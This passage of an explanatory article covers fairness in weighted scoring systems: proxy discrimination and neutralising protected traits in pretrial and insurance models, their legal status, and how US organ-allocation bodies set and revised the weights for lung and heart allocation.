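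This is perverse when allocating treatment, because it disregards illness caused by discrimination. But if the feature were an exam mark lowered by bad schooling, the same condition would compensate applicants for the schooling, while neutralising the trait would leave them at a disadvantage. A path-specific version lets the modeller decide which causal routes from the trait to the score are acceptable. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) cites work that applies it to insurance.

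The conflict with group measures also arises in other cases. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) constructs a case in which a price free of proxy discrimination fails all three of the most popular group-fairness conditions.

A difference in need also makes deletion more harmful. If need has a standard deviation of 1 within each group, a regression of the officials' judgements on need alone gives need a weight of 0.88 instead of 1, because high need partly indicates group membership. Deleting every feature correlated with the group would now remove need as well.

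A technical repair can unintentionally replace one requirement with another. The legal scholar Talia Gillis objects that machine-learning software may select race as an input in one sample and drop it in the next, which makes Pope and Sydnor's first step unstable. Yang and Dobbie reply that the modeller can first remove from each feature the part that race predicts, then use the adjusted features for both estimation and prediction. This is similar to a learned distance that gives zero length to differences linked to a trait. In a linear model, the adjustment equalises the groups' average scores. If the average need is 5 among members of a group and 4 among non-members, a member with a need of 5 and a non-member with a need of 4 would get the same score. The modeller would also need to know the race of everyone being scored.

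### The cost in accuracy

Yang and Dobbie measured the loss from removing race's influence, using records of 264,379 Black and white men whom New York City courts released before trial between 2008 and 2013. They predicted who would miss a court date, then simulated releasing the half with the lowest predicted risk.

| Model | Black share of those released | Share of those released who miss court |
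|---|---|---|
| Uses race | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Race deleted | 69.5% | 8.38% |
| Race neutralised | 70.4% | 8.40% |
| Weights from white defendants only | 70.3% | 8.42% |

Black men made up 76% of the sample. Neutralising race instead of deleting it raised the failure rate by 0.02 percentage points. Across the whole city, neutralising race would have released an estimated 3,500 more Black defendants over the period, with 76 more missed appearances. Deletion had already removed most of the effect of race, so proxies mattered less here than in the postcode example. The failure rate could rise more where the trait predicts the outcome more strongly.

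A missed court date is a real event, so a model that predicts it less accurately is less useful. Some outcomes are less reliable, such as rearrests, which partly reflect where the police patrol. But when a model predicts moral judgements, it may be less accurate only because it reproduces less of the judges' prejudice. In the example with postcodes, the mean squared error in predicting the officials' judgements is 0.058 after deleting the trait and 0.09 after neutralising it. Deletion has the lower error only because it reproduces part of the penalty.

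A fairer test compares two members, or two non-members, because the penalty then cancels out. The officials judge two members with equal need the same when they live in different postcodes. The neutralised model predicts this correctly, while the model without the trait puts the two members 0.36 apart.

### Whether the law allows it

Using race to estimate the weights may count as unequal treatment. Yang and Dobbie argue that the American constitution's guarantee of equal protection should allow it, because race is used only to ensure that nobody's score depends on it. They compare this to collecting data on race in the census, which a federal court upheld. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, warn that courts will probably regard many fairness techniques as "algorithmic affirmative action". They read recent cases on university admissions as barring formal numerical weights for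 race, whatever the purpose.

Adjusting scores to equalise group averages is riskier still. American law forbids employers to rescore tests by race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court also ruled against New Haven, which had discarded a firefighters' promotion exam because no Black candidate would have been immediately eligible for promotion. Neutralising the trait is easier to defend, since every candidate with the same permitted features gets the same score.

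The law on unintended effects is also in dispute. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, an employer can be liable for a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without justification. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared that Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, cannot constitutionally impose this liability. *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims. *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (Kim and Eisler, 2026) adds that a later administration could reverse the opinion.

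An employer therefore has legal reasons both to look for proxy effects and to be wary of using race to remove them. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintended bias. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell advises employers to review any policy that uses race or sex in employment decisions. Neither *Ricci* nor the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions concerned a model that is estimated using race and then gives everyone the same value for race, so the method's legal status is unsettled.

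In Europe, the ban on pricing by sex gives insurers a reason to remove proxy effects, but removing them requires data on the trait. Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge that collecting these data may conflict with customers' privacy, and do not claim that their formula meets any jurisdiction's legal definition of discrimination.

### Randomising the trait in a survey

A survey designer can break the link between trait and proxy by assigning the trait at random, independently of the other attributes. Half of the described applicants in each postcode are then members, so the average penalty is 0.3 in both, and the weight on postcode is zero even if the modeller leaves group membership out of the model. In a random-utility model, leaving it out adds to the apparent error and shrinks all the other weights, but the exchange rates between them stay roughly the same. Including the trait is still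 better, because it corrects for chance correlations and measures the penalty.

This works only if respondents see the trait. If the survey hides it, someone who knows the real neighbourhoods may assume that an applicant from postcode 1 has an 80% chance of being a member and one from postcode 2 a 20% chance. If they penalise applicants in proportion to that chance, they subtract 0.48 from the first and 0.12 from the second, and postcode again gets a weight of −0.36. The modeller can't correct this by including group in the model, because the survey never varied it.

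Showing the trait stops respondents from guessing it, but they may still infer income or religion from the postcode. Respondents who are embarrassed to mark down a group openly may mark down its postcode instead. The survey will then correctly measure the weight respondents give to postcode, but not their reasons for it, and the researcher has to decide whether postcode belongs in the metric.

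## How weights were set for allocating organs in the United States

Since March 2023, a weighted sum has determined which American patient gets the first offer of a donated lung. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) based the weights on a survey, an analysis of its old rules, simulations and the judgement of its lung committee. Federal law limited its choices.

The old rules sorted patients into 36 classes and ranked them within each class. Miller and Alcorn explain in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (2021) that a patient 251 nautical miles from the donor with a compatible blood type could not rank above one 249 miles away with an identical blood type, even if the first patient was much sicker. The new system, called continuous distribution, replaces the classes with a composite score from 0 to 100. Each attribute has a weight, which is the most points it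 can add to the score, and a rating scale, which sets the share of those points a patient gets.

| Attribute | Weight | What earns points |
|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 25 | Few expected days of life in the next year without a transplant |
| Expected survival | 25 | Each expected day of life in the first five years after a transplant |
| Blood type | 5 | Being incompatible with many donors |
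| Antibodies | 5 | Being incompatible with many donors |
| Height | 5 | Being incompatible with many donors |
| Childhood | 20 | Joining the list before the age of 18 |
| Past living donation | 5 | Having donated an organ |
| Efficiency | 10 | A short distance between donor and transplant hospital |

Each extra year that a patient is expected to live after the transplant adds 5 points. Having been a donor in the past therefore counts as much as one extra expected year, and being a child counts as much as four.

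Urgency and survival have equal weights but do not affect the ranking equally. *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) analysed adults on the waiting list in 2023 and 2024. The median candidate could expect to live 328 of the next 365 days without a transplant, which earns only 0.4 urgency points because the scale is a steep curve. A candidate with 30 expected days gets about 19. Urgency therefore determines the order among the sickest patients but barely affects the order of the rest.

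### From importance ratings to weights

The survey used the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare attributes two at a time and rate how much more important one is than the other, from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely). The method treats each rating as a ratio of two weights. Suppose a participant rates urgency 2 against survival, survival 3 against efficiency, and urgency 4 against efficiency. The reverse comparisons get the reciprocals:

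| | Urgency | Survival | Efficiency | Cube root of the row's product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 56% |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 32% |
| Efficiency | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.44 | 12% |

Dividing each cube root by their total, 3.58, gives the weights. The standard procedure uses the main eigenvector of the matrix, which gives the same answer for three items. The ratings are slightly inconsistent, because the first two imply that urgency is six times as important as efficiency, while the third rating is four. With the final weights, urgency counts about 4.6 times as much as efficiency.

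*Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) reports results from 196 participants. Of these, 44% worked at transplant hospitals and 31% were counted as patients, most of them transplant recipients or their relatives. Participants spent an average of eight minutes on the exercise.

Childhood came first in the average ranking across groups and efficiency came last, but the groups differed. Staff at organ recovery organisations ranked past living donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. Only hospital professionals ranked urgency first. When participants divided 100% between urgency and survival, hospital professionals gave urgency 56% and the general public gave it 36%, compared with 67% in the old score. Because hospital professionals outnumbered the others, Alcorn also calculated a version in which each of six groups counted equally, and warned the committee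 not to treat the exercise as an opinion poll.

Such ratings mean little unless people know what amounts they are comparing. The comparison with urgency concerned survival for at least one year after the transplant. Some participants objected that a year was too short, and the committee later extended the scale to five. On a linear scale worth 25 points, a full expected year of survival receives 25 points if the scale covers one year, but only 5 if it covers five. The answers therefore could not show how much weight participants wanted a year of survival to have relative to urgency.

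### Weights implied by the old rules

OPTN also hired researchers at the Research Triangle Institute to find, through a revealed-preference analysis, the weighted sum that best approximated the rankings under the old rules. Alcorn wanted this sum as a baseline, and as a fallback policy if the transplant community could not agree on anything more ambitious.

| Attribute | Old rules | Survey, groups counted equally | Adopted |
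|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7% | 18% | 25% |
| Expected survival | 3% | 19% | 25% |
| Biological disadvantages | 5% | 18% | 15% |
| Age | 4% | 22% | 20% |
| Past living donation | none | 11% | 5% |
| Distance or efficiency | 81% | 10% | 10% |

The figures for the old rules concern lungs from adult donors, and there the 4% for age favoured adults over children.

Alcorn notes that the 81% for distance comes from comparing a candidate at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, farther than a lung would normally travel. If points fell evenly with distance, limiting the range to 1,000 miles would reduce the share to about half. The old rules also sorted candidates by distance before almost anything else, and a weighted sum can imitate strict priority only by giving the first criterion a very large weight. Distance could therefore get this weight even if nobody thought it mattered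 eight times as much as medical need.

### Simulation and committee judgement

When the members of the lung committee did the exercise, they gave urgency a weight of 27% and survival 10%, whereas the wider survey weighted the two almost equally. According to OPTN (2020), the members then met to discuss exchange rates and pairwise comparisons in preparation for repeating the exercise.

Simulations helped to settle the difference. With 10% of the weight on efficiency, the model predicted 260 deaths on the waiting list if urgency and survival had equal weights and 231 if urgency had twice the weight of survival, compared with 435 under the old rules. Equal weights gave slightly better outcomes after transplant and, Miller and Alcorn report, the best combined survival. The choice still depended on a moral judgement about whether a death on the waiting list is worse than a death after a transplant.

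For children, a separate analysis by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found little further gain in transplant rates above a weight of 20%. The committee chose 20%, close to the survey result. It gave past donors less than the roughly 12% that survey participants had favoured, reasoning that these patients very rarely need a lung and that a larger weight would leave less for other factors.

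### What the law keeps out

Federal regulations require the OPTN to rank patients by objective medical criteria, make the best use of organs, avoid futile transplants, promote access and place organs efficiently. A separate statute requires it to address the particular needs of children. These requirements explain most of the attributes in the score, but they do not determine the weights.

The regulations also forbid allocation by a patient's place of residence or listing, except where another requirement, such as efficiency, makes it necessary. The score can therefore include points for proximity because long journeys cost money and risk delay, but not because a community wants to keep its own organs. The score has no term for race, sex or income, but it does use age, both in the points for children and in the survival predictions.

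Race can affect organ allocation even when the score leaves it out, as the kidney rules showed. Candidates who are not yet on dialysis start to accumulate waiting time when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below (healthy adults usually score above 90). A widely used formula from 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 20 was recorded at 23.2, and did not qualify until the unadjusted figure fell to 17.3. For someone losing 3 points a year, that is a delay of about eleven months.

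An auditor who changed a candidate's race while holding waiting time fixed would have found nothing wrong, because the multiplier had already altered the waiting time. OPTN barred race-based formulas in 2022, and from January 2023 it required hospitals to look for Black candidates who should have qualified earlier. This correction had to use race to identify the people the old formula had delayed. *Black kidney candidates are receiving waiting time modifications* gives the median correction as 1.7 years. Candidates receive one point per year of waiting, so that is worth 1.7 points, compared with the four points a past organ donor receives.

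### The correction for blood type

The lung committee wanted to treat every kind of biological disadvantage alike. If a fraction q of donors is incompatible with a patient, whether because of blood type, antibodies or height, the patient gets this share of the 5 points available:

(100^q − 1) / 99

Patients with blood type O can accept lungs only from type O donors, who make up about half of all donors. With q = 0.5, the formula gives 9/99, or 9.1%, of the published weight of 5, which is 0.455 points. No blood type rules out a larger share of donors, so blood type could never add as much as half a point.

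*Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (Swanner, 2023) reports that transplants for type O patients fell from 308 in the three months before the new system to 276 in the three months after, while they rose for every other blood type. Type O patients made up about half of the candidates, but their share of transplants fell from 45.8% to 35.4%. The share of type O lungs that went to type O patients fell from 86.3% to 67.5%.

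The committee had considered a larger weight and rejected it because the simulations predicted that type O patients would gain. But the simulated patients could receive lungs from donors of any blood type, so many of the predicted transplants were impossible.

The common curve was also flawed because it counted how many donors a patient could accept, but not how many other patients could accept the same donors. Type O patients can accept only type O lungs, and they compete for them with patients of every blood type.

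In September 2023 OPTN gave type O patients the full 5 points and type A patients 0.30. The weight on blood type stayed at 5, but type O's lead over type A grew from 0.41 points to 4.70. The earlier lead was equivalent to 30 days of expected survival after a transplant, and the new one to 343 days.

OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* reports that lung transplants for type O patients rose by 11.6% over the next three months. Lyden and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients and found that the transplant rate for type O rose by 29% but was still the lowest of any blood type.

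Estimates of the harm vary. OPTN put the loss at about 35 transplants in the first three months, while a University of Colorado team calculated 138 (Medical Xpress, 2024). Lyden and colleagues estimate that the corrected points would have moved about 58 transplants to type O patients, mostly from type A, over the six and a half months before the change. Predicted deaths on the list totaled about 105 either way, with between four and five fewer among type O patients under the corrected points. The case for the correction therefore rests on fairness between blood types.

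### More weight on distance

*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of early studies, reports higher transplant rates and fewer deaths on the waiting list under the composite score. The median distance lungs travelled rose from 193 nautical miles before the change to 417 in the three months after the blood-type correction.

In October 2025 the federal agency that oversees OPTN documented a rise in organs going to patients out of the ranked order. The rise had coincided with the new lung system. On 20 November OPTN's board responded with an emergency change that took effect in May 2026. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) sets out the new weights. Efficiency rises from 10% to 15%, and every other weight shrinks by the same proportion, so urgency falls from 25% to 23.61% and childhood from 20% to 18.89%. The exchange rates among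 the other attributes therefore stay the same, and being a child is still worth four expected years of life.

The change for distant patients was larger than the published weights suggest, because the board also replaced the distance scale. A patient 1,000 nautical miles away scored 1.25 points lower than one 400 nautical miles away under the old formulas, and scores 9 points lower under the new one. To make up the difference, the more distant patient used to need about three more months of expected life after the transplant, and now needs nearly two more years.

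The board acted before consulting the public. In a May 2026 comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, a member of the public wrote that the lung committee had unanimously opposed the change and that early modelling suggested more high-risk patients would die. The change expires after twelve months unless the board makes it permanent.

Work on other organs has gone more slowly. The American Society of Transplantation (2023) commented on plans for kidneys and pancreases in the summer of 2023, but the kidney committee was still developing its weights in early 2025. The 2024 policy for livers still sorted patients by class. A composite score for hearts was only under consideration in October 2026.

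### Comparing whole policies for hearts

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) argues that surveys like the one for lungs ask about the wrong thing, because participants have to say how much a patient's attribute should count when they presumably care about what the whole system achieves. The researchers instead showed people two sets of results that a heart allocation policy might produce, each described by six outcomes, and asked which they preferred. Participants could also answer that the choice was too close to call.

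Two of the outcomes are transplant rates for disadvantaged patients. One covers people from economically distressed communities, and the other covers people with blood type O or with antibodies that rule out more than half of donors. Someone who compares two patients can say whether blood type should matter, but not what proportion of type O patients should get a heart. That proportion depends on every decision made under the policy, as do the priorities over whole rules discussed earlier. People who compare outcomes also don't have to guess what an extra point for blood type would do, which the lung committee got wrong even with a simulator.

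The researchers assumed that each person's preferences follow a weighted sum of the six outcomes, each rescaled to between 0 and 1. Their algorithm chooses each pair so that the answer will rule out as many of the remaining possible weights as it can. After up to 30 questions, a second stage discards candidate weights until the remaining error is provably small, assuming the answers are accurate. The 26 respondents, recruited from academic communities, needed between 17 and 74 questions each, and about 40 on average. The study excluded people who gave up early.

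Each respondent then answered ten more questions. The fitted weights predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80.0% without those that were too close to call. Thirteen respondents had also explained their choices in words. Language models that read the explanations predicted at most 79.2% of this group's answers, while the fitted weights predicted 82.3%. This shows that the explanations added little, but the difference of four answers out of 130 is too small to show that the fitted weights are better.

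Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the weights and trained a neural network to allocate hearts according to the result. They trained it on records from early 2019 and tested it by simulating the rest of that year.

| Outcome | Average weight | Current rules | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% |
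| Transplant within a year of listing | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged | 0.10 | 58.5% | 59.5% |
| Transplant rate, distressed communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Miles travelled per donor | 0.04 | 610 | 731 |

The current rules achieved 66% of the value of the best allocation possible with perfect foresight, as measured by the respondents' average weights, and the new policy achieved 95%. Most of that gain did not require a survey, since a simple policy that gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in years of life reached 92%. The survey weights had more effect on who benefited. The simple policy lowered the transplant rate for biologically disadvantaged patients to 56.2%, while the new policy raised it.

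Respondents disagreed widely about the weight for these patients, which averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16. The 26 academics were also a narrower group than the 196 people in the lung survey, who included many patients. And a weighted sum of outcomes cannot express every view about fairness. It keeps rewarding a higher transplant rate for a disadvantaged group even after that group's rate exceeds everyone else's. Someone who wants equal rates would need to add a term for the gap between groups.

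If the network raised the rate for distressed communities based on where patients live, the policy could also conflict with the federal ban on allocating organs by place of residence.

The approach still relies on a simulator to predict what each policy will do, so an error like the one about blood type could also lead to a poor choice of policy. In the lung system, the committee had to reconsider its points for blood type because it had chosen them partly on the basis of the false prediction. With this approach, however, respondents who had said how much they valued a higher transplant rate for type O patients would not need to change their answers. The researchers could correct the simulator and search for a new policy with the same weights.
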